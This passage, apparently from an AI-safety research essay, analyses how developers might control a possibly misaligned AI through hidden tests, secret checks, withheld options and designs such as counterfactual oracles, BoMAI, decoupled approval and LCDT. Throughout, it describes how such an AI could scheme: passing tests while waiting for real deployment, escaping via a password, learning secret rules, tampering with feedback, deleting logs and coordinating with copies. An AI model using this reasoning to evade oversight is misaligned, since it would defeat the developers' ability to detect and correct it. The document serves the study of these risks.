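How the driver evaluates his choice depends on which decision theory he uses. Under causal decision theory (CDT), he considers only what his choice causes, so he asks what happens if he changes his action at this exit and keeps to the plan at the other. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), he treats his choice as evidence of what he does at the other exit. Since he would make the same choice at both, he evaluates them together.

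With CDT and SIA, continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change his plan. With CDT and SSA, continuing is worth about 1.67 and leaving about 1.33, so he wants to continue every time. With EDT and SSA, dividing each trip's probability among its exits leaves the trip's total unchanged, so he gets the original formula again, 4p − 3p², and keeps his plan. The troublesome calculation above combines SIA with the evidential idea that one choice settles both exits. It counts the second exit twice, once as a consequence of the choice at the first and once as a place where he might already be.

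| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | Keeps the plan | Abandons it |
| SSA | Abandons it | Keeps the plan |

The two pairings that keep the plan do so in general, and Chen and colleagues assume that their AI uses one of them. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, studies the same two as alternatives to planning in advance. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows that in a broad class of games, agents that combine CDT with a rule like SIA maximise their payoff as judged in advance, while agents that use a rule like SSA instead sometimes do not. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because planning a trip and acting at an exit call for different considerations.

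For the server AI, the choice of belief rule makes little difference. With R = 9 and ten tests, it passes them all 13% of the time, so in any given task it assigns a probability of 1.3% to being in real use under SIA and 1.2% under SSA. The pairing of belief rule and decision rule matters more, because an AI with an inconsistent pairing might not follow the plan that the theorems predict. Nobody has shown that language models pair these rules consistently.

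Even a consistent pairing does not always lead to the best plan. Suppose there are at least two tests and the AI plans to use the password every time. Under CDT, it sees no benefit in reporting the password once, because it would fail another test anyway. The plan is therefore stable, even though the developer catches the AI every time and the AI gains nothing.

### Finding the best plan

The gap between stable plans and best plans also matters for computation. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* explains that finding the best plan means finding the highest point of a polynomial whose variables are the agent's probabilities. The driver's polynomial has one variable and one peak, but the polynomial for an AI facing many recognisably different scenes has many variables and may have many peaks. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose payoff is within a fixed margin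 of the best.

The paper's 61 test problems include simulation games, randomly generated decision trees, and searches for suitable candidates in which the agent forgets the unsuitable ones. The exact solver finished 28% of them within the time limit. The faster methods look for plans that an agent using CDT and SIA would have no reason to revise, and the most reliable one found such a plan in 98% of the problems. However, the paper constructs an example in which these methods find a plan arbitrarily worse than the best one.

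The proof of Proposition 3 assumes only that the AI avoids plans under which it loses on average from deployment, not that it finds its best plan. An AI with such a losing plan could always do better by misbehaving slightly more often, so even a method that looks only for small improvements would move away from that plan. The exact passing rates in the tables above do depend on the AI finding its best reply, and a real AI might do worse.

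### Deals and simulations outside the developer's control

Krueger worried that acausal trade (cooperation without any contact) might defeat the approach. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how this could work. A predictor puts $1,000 in a clear box, and puts $1 million in an opaque box only if it predicts that you will take only the opaque box. Causal decision theory (CDT) seems to recommend taking both boxes, because the predictor has already made its choice.

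But if the predictor makes its prediction by simulating you, you may be the simulation. *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) points out that the simulation would be useless if you could tell you were in it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that CDT might then recommend taking only the opaque box. If you think there is a 50% chance that you are the simulation, and you care about how much money the real you gets, leaving the clear box gains an expected $500,000 and costs an expected $500.

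A hidden test works similarly. The developer runs a copy of the AI and gives another copy real work only if the first one behaves. The model therefore already includes the assumption that copies of one AI choose alike. An AI that uses evidential decision theory (EDT) accounts for this directly, and if it also uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it arrives at the same advance plan as before.

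Trade with other agents is different because it changes the payoffs. If an AI expects some distant agent to reward it for escaping, R goes up. Proposition 3 still holds, but the developer may need more tests, and the AI will find it worthwhile to wait for proof of real use even when such proof is rarer. A reward for honest work would undermine screening more. Another misaligned AI might offer one, for example, because it wants this AI to stay in use until a better opportunity comes along. If the reward outweighed the AI's dislike of honest work and there were enough tests, the AI would pass all of them.

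Such deals also have to work without negotiation. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) separates two kinds of problem in conflict between advanced AI systems. In one, the systems agree on the outcome they want and only have to find a way to reach it, which greater ability helps with. In the other, several outcomes would be better for everyone, but each system prefers a different one. DiGiovanni sees no obvious guarantee that greater ability solves the second. This makes successful acausal trade less certain but doesn't rule it out, and expecting a reward is enough to change an AI's behaviour.

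Simulations run by others, which Kokotajlo brought up, raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the server AI thinks a scene might belong to an unknown simulator who is as likely to reward using the password as reporting it. If the rewards are equal, they cancel out, and the AI's best plan stays the same. If the AI thinks one of these possibilities is even slightly more likely, and the reward is large enough, that possibility could outweigh everything the developer has arranged. The developer controls the number and appearance of its own tests, but not what the AI believes about who else might be running simulations.

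## Hiding how the agent is judged, or what it could do

An AI that knows a task is real may still not know which parts of its work the developer will check. It may also never think of some harmful action it could take. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about both kinds of ignorance, mostly with students, employees and loan applicants in mind. To rely on these theorems, a developer would have to show that an AI will remain as ignorant as those people.

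### Secret exams

Teachers worry that students who know what a test covers will learn nothing else. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this problem to deterring drivers from speeding. If the police announce which roads they are watching, drivers slow down on those roads and speed on the others. If the police keep this secret, drivers slow down everywhere if the expected fine is high enough and speed everywhere if it isn't.

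Suppose that a course has 100 topics and the examiner picks 20 of them at random. Learning a topic costs the student 1, and she earns a reward for each exam topic that she knows:

| Reward per exam topic known | Topics learned if the exam is secret | Topics learned if the examiner announces the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 |

If an exam's topics are secret and each has a 20% chance of coming up, learning a topic is worth 1.2 on average when the reward is 6, but only 0.8 when the reward is 4. Secrecy motivates students to learn only if the reward is above 5. Announcing the topics motivates them with any reward above 1, but only to learn the 20 topics on the exam.

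The examiner pays about 1 per topic learned, whether the exam is secret or announced. A secret exam with a reward of just over 5 pays out about 100 for 100 topics, and an announced exam with a reward of just over 1 pays out about 20 for 20. Secrecy saves on marking, since the student learns the whole course while the examiner marks a fifth of it.

Lazear finds that the best rule depends on the costs of learning and of monitoring. If learning a topic cost 2 and the reward were 6, a student would learn nothing for an exam whose topics were secret, but would learn 20 topics if they were announced. He concludes that examiners should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning costly.

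For the server AI, the 100 topics could be 100 kinds of misbehaviour, 20 of which the developer has time to check for. The effort of learning a topic then corresponds to what the AI gives up by not misbehaving in that way. A badly misaligned AI would give up a lot, so secret checks may not restrain it at all. Announced checks might prevent the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they cover, but that is hardly enough if the other 80 include escaping.

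The example also assumes that the AI cannot predict the checks better than chance. Suppose it works out that 50 of the topics each have a 30% chance of being checked and the other 50 a 10% chance. With a reward of 6, it now covers only the likelier 50, and the developer would have to raise the reward above 10 to make it cover all 100 again. With a reward of 4, this knowledge helps the developer, because the AI covers 50 topics instead of none. A developer who relies on secret checks would therefore have to show that the AI cannot guess them from past checks or from knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are easy to check for.

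### A scoring rule decided by coin toss

People who know exactly how they will be scored often exploit the scoring rule. American law schools, for example, have cut full-time enrollment to raise the median test scores used in a published ranking. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they did not know which parts the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when the benefits of this kind of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks.

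In the model, an agent divides his effort between two tasks, and only he knows which one is easier for him. If he puts effort e into the easier task and h into the harder one, his cost is ½(e + λh)², where λ > 1 measures how much harder the second task is. The principal wants him to do both, but sees only a noisy measure of his performance on each.

Ederer and colleagues first suppose that the agent knows how much he will earn for each unit of measured performance on each task. They prove that no menu of such pay schemes gets both types of agent to work on both tasks. To get an agent to work on his harder task, the principal has to pay λ times as much for it as for his easier one. But this offer is even more attractive to an agent who finds that task easier, who will accept it and work only on that task.

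The principal can do better by tossing a coin. In the simplest version, the agent earns β per unit of performance on whichever task the coin selects, and nothing for the other. A risk-averse agent then works on both, to avoid having neglected the one that pays. As long as he does some of each, his efforts satisfy

e + λh = β/(1 + λ) and e − h = ln λ/(rβ)

where r measures his aversion to risk. The table shows the result when the harder task costs him 20% more (λ = 1.2) and β = 1.

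| Risk aversion, r | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

If r is below about 0.4, the agent ignores the harder task altogether.

The coin toss has a cost, because a risk-averse agent demands higher pay when his wage is uncertain. Ederer and colleagues prove that a suitable announced scheme is better for the principal in each of these cases:

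- The principal knows which task the agent finds easier.
- The agent finds both tasks equally easy, and the errors in measuring them are not perfectly correlated.
- The agent minds risk too little for the coin toss to make him work on both tasks.
- The agent's preference between the tasks is at least as strong as the principal's desire for balance.

If the principal cares enough about balance, the coin toss is the best option when the agent's preference between the tasks is very weak. It is also best when the agent is very risk-averse and the principal measures performance precisely, or when the measurement errors are tiny or almost the same for both tasks. In these extreme cases, the principal does nearly as well as if it knew which task the agent preferred.

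A developer would have to establish that the assumption of risk aversion holds for an AI. Standard reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its average reward, and the average of the two scoring rules rewards both tasks equally. A system that maximised only this average would do the easier task and ignore the other. (The student in the exam example doesn't need to be risk-averse, because each topic takes separate effort and is worth learning by itself.) However, an AI that cannot turn down work cannot demand extra pay for risk, so the main drawback of the coin toss might disappear.

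In this case the AI is also less likely to discover the hidden rule. It can know everything about the scheme except how the coin will land, and the developer need not toss the coin until the work is finished. Ederer and colleagues get the same results when the principal chooses the odds while the agent is working, so the principal does not have to commit to them in advance. But if the developer in practice favours the task that is easier to score, an AI that notices this will concentrate on that task.

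### Secret rules that people try to learn

People can try to work out a fixed rule even when it is secret. German volunteers, for instance, pooled their data to reverse-engineer the country's secret credit-scoring algorithm. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that designs its lending rule to withstand applicants who adjust their records to meet it, and also keeps the rule secret. The applicants try to learn the rule from past decisions.

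Suppose applicants' true scores follow a standard normal distribution, and those with a score of 0 or more will repay. An applicant can inflate her score, but a loan is worth the effort only if she needs to add at most 2 points. If the bank publishes a threshold of 2, everyone who will repay can reach it and nobody else finds it worthwhile, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose that the bank keeps the threshold secret and applicants come to believe that it is 1.9. Those with scores between 0 and 1.9 inflate them to 1.9, and those with scores between 1.9 and 2 leave theirs unchanged. The bank rejects both groups because the true threshold is 2. Together they make up 48% of all applicants, and everyone in the two groups would have repaid. If nobody inflated their score, using a threshold of 1.9 instead of 2 would change the decision for only 0.6% of applicants. Overestimating the threshold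 does much less damage. If applicants believe that it is 2.1, the bank loses only the 4% with scores between 0 and 0.1, who think that a loan is out of reach.

Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the bank's rule, f̂ is what applicants believe it to be, and err(f, f̂) is the share of decisions that the bank gets wrong when applicants respond to f̂. Let E be the set of applicants for whom the bank's decision depends on whether they respond to f or to f̂. Their main theorem implies that secrecy hurts the bank whenever

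P(E) > 2 err(f, f)

This is because secrecy can correct only the mistakes the bank would make with a public rule. If secrecy changes more than twice that many decisions, most of the changes must be new mistakes. In the example, the public rule makes no mistakes and E contains 48% of applicants.

In a simulation with the same kind of population, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions. It levelled off at about 30 points once each had seen roughly 100, even though applicants had by then learned the rule almost perfectly. With records of 20,222 real loan requests, the price was about 9 points when applicants had seen few decisions and about 4 points when they had seen 4,096.

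In another simulated population, secrecy reduced the bank's errors. But when the rule is secret, the bank no longer knows how applicants will respond. Ghalme and colleagues prove that if the bank could predict what applicants will come to believe, it could learn a good rule from enough data, much as it can when the rule is public.

A developer who scores AI systems before deployment is in a similar position, but would probably mind accepting a dangerous system far more than rejecting a safe one, whereas the price of opacity counts both mistakes equally. Ghalme and colleagues also prove that, for a given rule, secrecy can only turn acceptances into rejections, which may suit the developer. Suppose the bank had set its threshold at 1. If it publishes this, it accepts the 34% of applicants with scores between −1 and 0, who will not repay. If it keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe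 it is 0.9, the bank rejects that group, but also the 34% with scores between 0 and 1, who would have repaid. The bank makes as many mistakes as before, so the price of opacity is zero, but it no longer makes any bad loans.

This protection is fragile. If applicants inflate their scores to 1.1 to be safe, 32% of all applicants get loans they will not repay. To rely on a secret rule, a developer would have to show that a misaligned AI cannot learn it well enough to pass with a small margin.

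### Options that never come to mind

Employees often work at a certain pace out of habit, without considering that they could change it. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) models such employees. An employee's output depends on her effort and on luck, and her employer sees only the output. An employee who is unaware that she can choose her effort supplies a fixed default amount, τ.

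The employer can offer a contract that does not mention effort. The employee then carries on as usual for a fixed wage w, and the employer only has to make the job worth accepting:

V(w) − C(τ) ≥ u

Here V is the value she places on her wage, C is her cost of effort, and u is what she could get elsewhere. If the employer instead writes the desired effort into the contract, she realises that she has a choice, and with a fixed wage she would do as little as possible. The employer therefore has to make her pay depend on results, so that she would choose the effort the employer wants. This extra condition is called an incentive constraint. Meeting it costs the employer money, because pay that depends on results exposes the employee to bad luck, and she wants compensation for that.

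Making the worker aware enlarges her choice set, which lets the employer get an effort other than her default, τ, but it adds an incentive constraint. Von Thadden and Zhao prove that the employer should leave her unaware if τ falls within a range around the ideal effort, and should make her aware otherwise. In one of their numerical examples, the ideal effort is about 0.42, and the employer leaves her unaware if her default is between 0.18 and 0.64. If she were aware, she would exert an effort of only 0.23 under the best contract.

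The server AI resembles this employee if it has never considered copying itself elsewhere and reports passwords out of habit. Its default behaviour is what the developer wants, so by the theorem the developer does better to say nothing. A written rule against self-copying would make the AI aware of the option, and the developer would then need a way to enforce the rule.

Silence is risky if the AI can think of the option unprompted. Suppose enforcement lowers the developer's payoff by 5, and an AI that knows of the option and faces no enforcement lowers it by 1,000. Silence is then better only if the AI's chance of discovering the option is below 0.5%. In von Thadden and Zhao's basic model, this chance is zero because the employee learns of her choice only from the contract. The developer would have to show that the chance is close to zero for an AI that tries out many actions in training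 and has read about other systems escaping.

### Aware agents among unaware ones

The employer's problem is harder when some employees are aware and it cannot tell which. Aware employees pretend to be unaware, take the fixed wage and slack off. To discourage this, the employer has to pay aware employees more than they could get elsewhere and tie even unaware employees' pay partly to results.

Von Thadden and Zhao prove that if the share of aware employees is below a certain threshold, the employer leaves the others unaware, and if it is above the threshold, the employer makes everyone aware. In a later paper, *Multi-task agency with unawareness* (2014), they show that when the work has several dimensions, even aware agents can end up with incentives that are inefficiently strong or weak.

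An AI that discovers a harmful option has a similar reason to act as if it hadn't. When a model behaves well, the developer may be unable to tell whether it has never thought of the option or is waiting for a better moment to use it. If many of the developer's models discover the option, the case for not mentioning it fails, but the developer may not notice.

Aware employees in the model also have no incentive to tell their colleagues what they know, because they benefit from the generous terms the employer offers while others are unaware. This may not hold for copies of one AI. If the copies share a goal that several of them could advance by escaping, a copy that discovers how to escape gains by telling the rest.

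### Offers that make the agent suspicious

A contract can arouse suspicion without mentioning the hidden option. To separate aware employees from unaware ones, the employer may offer a choice of two pay schemes. An unaware employee has no idea why there are two. Von Thadden and Zhao suppose that she starts to wonder, and that with probability δ she works out the whole situation. If a share s of employees was aware at first, the share after the offer is

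s + (1 − s)δ

With s = 10% and δ = 50%, this comes to 55%. The employer may then do better by offering everyone the same fixed wage, which looks natural to an unaware employee, and tolerating the few aware employees who exploit it.

An AI could react to odd instructions in the same way. Suppose the developer forbids the server AI to open connections to outside machines at night, without giving a reason. The rule does not mention copying, but an AI that asks why the rule exists may soon think of copying. A developer could lower δ by giving only instructions that make sense without the hidden option. But a more capable AI is probably better at working out the reasons for instructions, so a δ measured on one model may be too low for the next.

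An offer is most likely to reveal an option that the agent knows about but isn't thinking of. Von Thadden and Zhao also allow for agents who can only follow their default, so even a full description of the option doesn't change what they do.

### Events that never come to mind

An agent may know all of its options but overlook something that could happen. Auster (2012), in *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, gives the example of a firm whose product may harm consumers and lead to a recall. The owner knows this, but the manager she wants to hire has never thought of it. If the contract mentions a recall, he becomes aware of the possibility.

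If the owner doesn't tell the agent that a recall is possible, she can write a contract that pays him nothing after one, and he won't ask for compensation for that risk. But a recall is also evidence of how hard he worked, and she can use it to motivate him only if he knows it could happen. Suppose that the average wage needed to make him work hard is 100 if his pay does not depend on recalls, and 90 if it does. Let p be the chance of a recall when he works hard. Keeping quiet then costs the owner 100(1 − p) on average, and telling him costs 90, so she should tell him if p is below 10%. Auster concludes that the best contract mentions events that are unlikely but reveal a lot about effort. If the owner could observe effort directly, she would not mention any of the events he is unaware of.

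Suppose the server AI doesn't know that a backup system keeps a second copy of the logs. The second copy may reveal misbehavior, but it cannot deter the AI. If the developer tells the AI about the backup, it may behave better or look for a way to delete both copies. Auster's model leaves out this last possibility, because the manager can choose only how hard to work and cannot tamper with the evidence.

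Under mild conditions, the incomplete contract in Auster's model gives the manager no cause for suspicion, because it is exactly what the owner would have offered if she knew only what he knows. But this assumes he does not realize he might be missing something. Auster suggests that the contract could include a clause giving him nothing in any case it does not list. A careful reader might ask what those cases could be, and current language models can ask that too. For an AI, the developer would have to show that it does not look for possibilities it has overlooked, or that it would not find the hidden one if it did.

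The owner also has to be the manager's only source of information about the hidden event. Auster shows that when several employers compete for the same manager, he ends up fully aware, because each employer can win him over by pointing out what its rivals' contracts leave out. If he rejects contracts that make no sense to him, this result holds only with enough competitors. A widely used AI interacts with many users and other AI systems, any of which might mention the hidden event for their own reasons.

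## Ignorance of effects and indifference to them

Krueger also proposed keeping an AI ignorant of what its actions do to the world. Suppose the server AI knows that its server is real but thinks there is a 10% chance that the password still works. To the AI, reporting the password is worth 0, an escape is worth 5 and a failed attempt is worth −1. Using the password is then worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 on average, so the AI reports it.

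This AI would escape if it learned that the password worked. If it placed no value on escaping, the developer would not need to hide anything about the password. Most formal work on AI systems and their effects removes the AI's incentive in this way and leaves its knowledge intact. It therefore addresses a different question from Krueger's, although some of the designs also use ignorance.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

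*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for inferring an agent's incentives from a diagram. A rectangle marks the agent's decision, an octagon the payoff it tries to maximise, and a circle any other variable. Arrows run from causes to effects. A dotted arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

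The server AI's diagram contains two chains:

- use or report → escape → payoff
- password works → escape → payoff

The AI does not know whether the password works, so there is no dotted arrow from "password works" to the decision. Hiding an effect means leaving out such a dotted arrow.

An agent has an observation incentive for something if seeing it before deciding would raise the agent's best expected payoff. If the server AI could first check whether the password worked, it would use the password only when it did, raising its expected payoff from 0 to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Hiding an effect from an AI that cares about it therefore gives the AI a reason to find out. Everitt and colleagues mention a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards. The server AI would gain nothing by checking the password if it placed no value on escaping.

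An agent has an intervention incentive for something if controlling it would raise the agent's best expected payoff. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can have this incentive only if a chain of arrows still leads from the thing to the payoff once any dotted arrows that carry no useful information are deleted. If there is such a chain, the agent has the incentive for at least some choice of probabilities and payoffs.

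To act on the incentive, the agent also needs a chain from its decision to the thing. A developer can therefore remove the incentive, or the ability to act on it, by breaking the corresponding chain, without hiding anything from the agent.

However, the drawing may lack an arrow that exists in reality. Someone found a sequence of moves that makes Super Mario run arbitrary code, and an agent could in principle use such a sequence to rewrite its own score. No designer would have drawn an arrow from the moves to the scoring program.

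### Answers that people either read or score

A system that only answers questions, earning 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, can earn points by making its answers come true if people read them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy, scares off its investors and so causes the bankruptcy. In the diagram, one path runs from the answer to the state of the world to the reward.

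Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy in 2017, the counterfactual oracle. After submitting a question, the developer tosses a biased coin to choose between two modes:

- In read mode, people read the answer, and the system's reward is 0 whatever happens.
- In reward mode, nobody reads the answer. Once the truth is known, a machine compares it with the answer and gives the reward.

Read mode removes the arrows into the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence the world. The system does have that incentive in reward mode, but it can't act on it because this mode removes the arrow from its answer to the world.

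Suppose that a company has a 10% chance of going bankrupt if nobody reads the answer or if people read that it will survive. If they read that it will go bankrupt, the chance rises to 95%. The table shows the expected reward for an ordinary system and for a counterfactual oracle that is in reward mode 1% of the time:

| Answer | Ordinary system | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| "It will survive" | 0.8 | 0.008 |
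| "It will go bankrupt" | 0.9 | −0.008 |

The ordinary system predicts bankruptcy, and its prediction usually causes it. The oracle predicts survival because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, and in those cases the company usually survives. Its answers describe a world in which nobody reads them, so they are less useful when the reader's reaction matters.

The diagrams also imply that learning the mode would not change the oracle's behavior in reward mode, since accuracy is still the best policy there. In read mode, every answer earns 0, so an oracle that knew the mode would have no reason to manipulate anybody, but also no reason to be accurate. Ignorance of the mode is therefore necessary for the oracle to be useful, but not for it to be safe.

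This holds only if the oracle cares about nothing except its reward. Suppose it also gains an amount M if the company goes bankrupt. If it knows that people will read the answer, it predicts bankruptcy however small M is, because it has no reward to lose. If it doesn't know the mode, it weighs a loss of 0.01 × 1.6 = 0.016 in reward against a gain of 0.99 × 0.85 × M, so it stays accurate as long as M is below about 0.019. If half of all questions were in reward mode, it would stay accurate up to an M of about 1.9.

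For such an oracle, reward mode works like one of Chen and colleagues' hidden tests. The developer can hide the mode by tossing a coin after the oracle has answered, as with the coin toss between two scoring rules. This fails if people always read the answers to certain questions, such as urgent ones.

The analysis also covers only one question at a time. An oracle that cared about its rewards for later questions could use an answer in read mode to influence what people asked next.

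### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) apply similar reasoning to an agent that could take on almost any task. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.

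The agent works in episodes and tries to maximise only its reward for the current one. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. In a ten-step episode, an agent that persuaded the operator to leave after four steps would earn at most 4 instead of 10. Anything the operator did outside would come too late to raise the agent's reward.

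Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it, and the room is not meant to hide that world. They argue that even an omniscient agent would carry on with its task, because it would gain nothing by seizing power outside. The design requires the agent to know that outside events cannot change its reward for the current episode.

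The agent has to learn this, and its experience may not be enough. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, one that its reward is the number the operator types and another that its reward is the number the computer's memory ends up holding. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the data. But an agent that believed the memory hypothesis might trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the memory.

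The data cannot settle the matter, so Cohen and colleagues use the agent's prior, the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts observations and rewards. The program can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells during an episode. Each of those cells multiplies the program's prior weight by a number β below 1. A program that tracks the outside world during an episode presumably needs extra cells. If it needs 20 more, its weight falls by a factor of about a million when β = 0.5 and 10<sup>20</sup> when β = 0.1.

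They call a world-model "benign" if, roughly, the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. The agent plans with whichever world-model it currently finds most probable. Their main safety theorem is that

lim<sub>β→0</sub> P(from some episode on, the agent's world-model is always benign) = 1

The theorem rests on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. It holds that any sufficiently accurate world-model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one. This is plausible, because modelling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone. But a world-model that simplified the room very slightly might have enough memory left for a crude, mistaken rule about the outside. Cohen and colleagues do not prove that this cannot happen.

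In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) specify the prior more fully. They also count a program's internal states as memory, so that doubling the number of states carries the same penalty as adding a cell. They then compare successful agents on ten standard simulated tasks. The smallest successful neural networks tended to be wider on larger tasks, with 8 to 24 units on the three smallest tasks and as many as 1,600 on one of the largest. They present this mainly as evidence that researchers could test the assumption.

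The agent must also start with some weight on the true hypothesis about the whole world, which makes it impossible to build in practice. And the theorem describes only the agent's eventual behavior. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. So the agent's safety during this early period depends partly on its ignorance.

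The design also does not prevent deception. The agent's reward comes from the operator, so it has an incentive to give him convincing but wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people can safely correct such failures by trial and error if the agent has no ambitions outside the room. They also consider whether the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside. They argue that he could defeat such a threat by doing nothing once he left, since the agent can affect the outside world only through him.

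One of their variants is meant to make deception less likely. After reading the agent's text, the operator states a probability for some future event, and the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happens. If the event occurs, raising his estimate from 50% to 90% improves the score from −0.69 to −0.11. The agent could also raise its score by bringing about the events it had led him to expect. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues have the agent predict the record of events as a sequence that does not depend on its actions. The agent can know a lot about those events, but its calculations leave out its own influence on them.

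### Rating an action the agent did not take

An agent can also raise its reward by interfering with the feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action and then receives a rating of that action. If the action inflates its own rating, training reinforces it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) breaks this connection by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other.

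Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor gives working a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating is being recorded. Under ordinary training, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10. With decoupled approval, tampering adds 10 to half the ratings of each action. The average recorded rating is therefore 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so training favours working.

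Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Let c be the amount added, k the action that the supervisor rates, and π(k) the probability that the policy gives to it. Because the agent draws its two actions independently, the corruption's average contribution to the training update is

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)] = E[c] × 0 = 0

The second average is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some of them lowers others.

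They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded its feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. The table gives results for some of the training methods:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
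| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the alarm. Ordinary approval already helped a lot. The supervisor's rating takes long-term consequences into account, so training can be short-sighted, rewarding each action only for its own rating. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across a block but did not go looking for one. MONA, a later method that David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025), also combines short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. It is meant to reduce reward hacking that takes several steps.

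The guarantee fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the supervisor is rating tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, tampering receives an average recorded rating of 10p, compared with 1 for working, so training favours working only while p is below 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work when such actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work. They also assume that the supervisor's ratings are accurate.

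Decoupled approval answers Krueger's question only loosely, because the agent may know exactly how the blocks record its feedback and what pushing them would do. The method controls which behaviour training reinforces, so it helps against an agent that tampers because tampering has been rewarded. It does not protect against a schemer that behaves well throughout training for its own reasons, since training then has no bad behaviour to discourage. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could still have an incentive to tamper after training that prevented it from tampering.

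### Reasoning as if nobody will react

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and Adam Shimi propose changing how the agent reasons. They start from causal decision theory, in which an agent considers what its choice will cause. Under their "lonely" version, LCDT, the agent assumes that its choice has no effect on other agents' decisions or its own later ones. In a diagram, the agent cuts the last arrow on every path from its current decision to another decision and fills the gap with a fixed guess about what it was going to do.

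The agent keeps all its knowledge. It makes the cuts only while deciding, and can otherwise maintain and improve an accurate picture of how people react to it. But it cannot see any point in trying to change what they decide. The server AI would therefore see no benefit in reporting the password to win the developer's trust, and would use the password if it wanted to escape.

Hubinger and Shimi want misaligned agents to reveal themselves in this way. One of their test problems resembles Chen and colleagues' game. An agent cannot tell whether it is in training or real use. Defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in real use, and ends the game either way. Cooperating takes the agent to the next task, or earns 0 if there are no more. With one task of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d expects

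d + (1 − d) × 4d = 5d − 4d²

It does best by defecting 62.5% of the time. (The post gives one third, which is correct for the absent-minded driver's original payoffs but not for these.) An LCDT agent always defects, because it gains from defecting in real use and thinks its choice makes no difference in training, where an overseer decides what happens next. The developer therefore catches it in training.

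This result depends on the agent's ignorance as well as on LCDT. If the agent knew it was in training, it would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and might cooperate. The developer would then learn nothing about what the agent would do in real use.

LCDT also severely limits what an agent can do. Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge that an LCDT agent could not even ask somebody to open a door, because it would not expect the request to have any effect. They would use such agents mainly to imitate people, which requires predicting what people do but not influencing it.

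Readers of the post raised several further objections:

- **The burnt kite.** An agent considers burning a kite that somebody is flying. Under LCDT, this cannot change the person's choices, so the agent has to predict that they will go on steering a kite that no longer exists. A defender accepted this, since the strange predictions arise only while the agent is deciding and do not affect what it learns.
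- **The rewired buttons.** An agent expects somebody to press button A and swaps what buttons A and B do. It hasn't influenced the person's choice, only the result. It has no reason to hide the swap, but if developers train away every trick they notice, the ones they don't notice will remain.
- **The deleted agent.** An agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future self will act the same either way.
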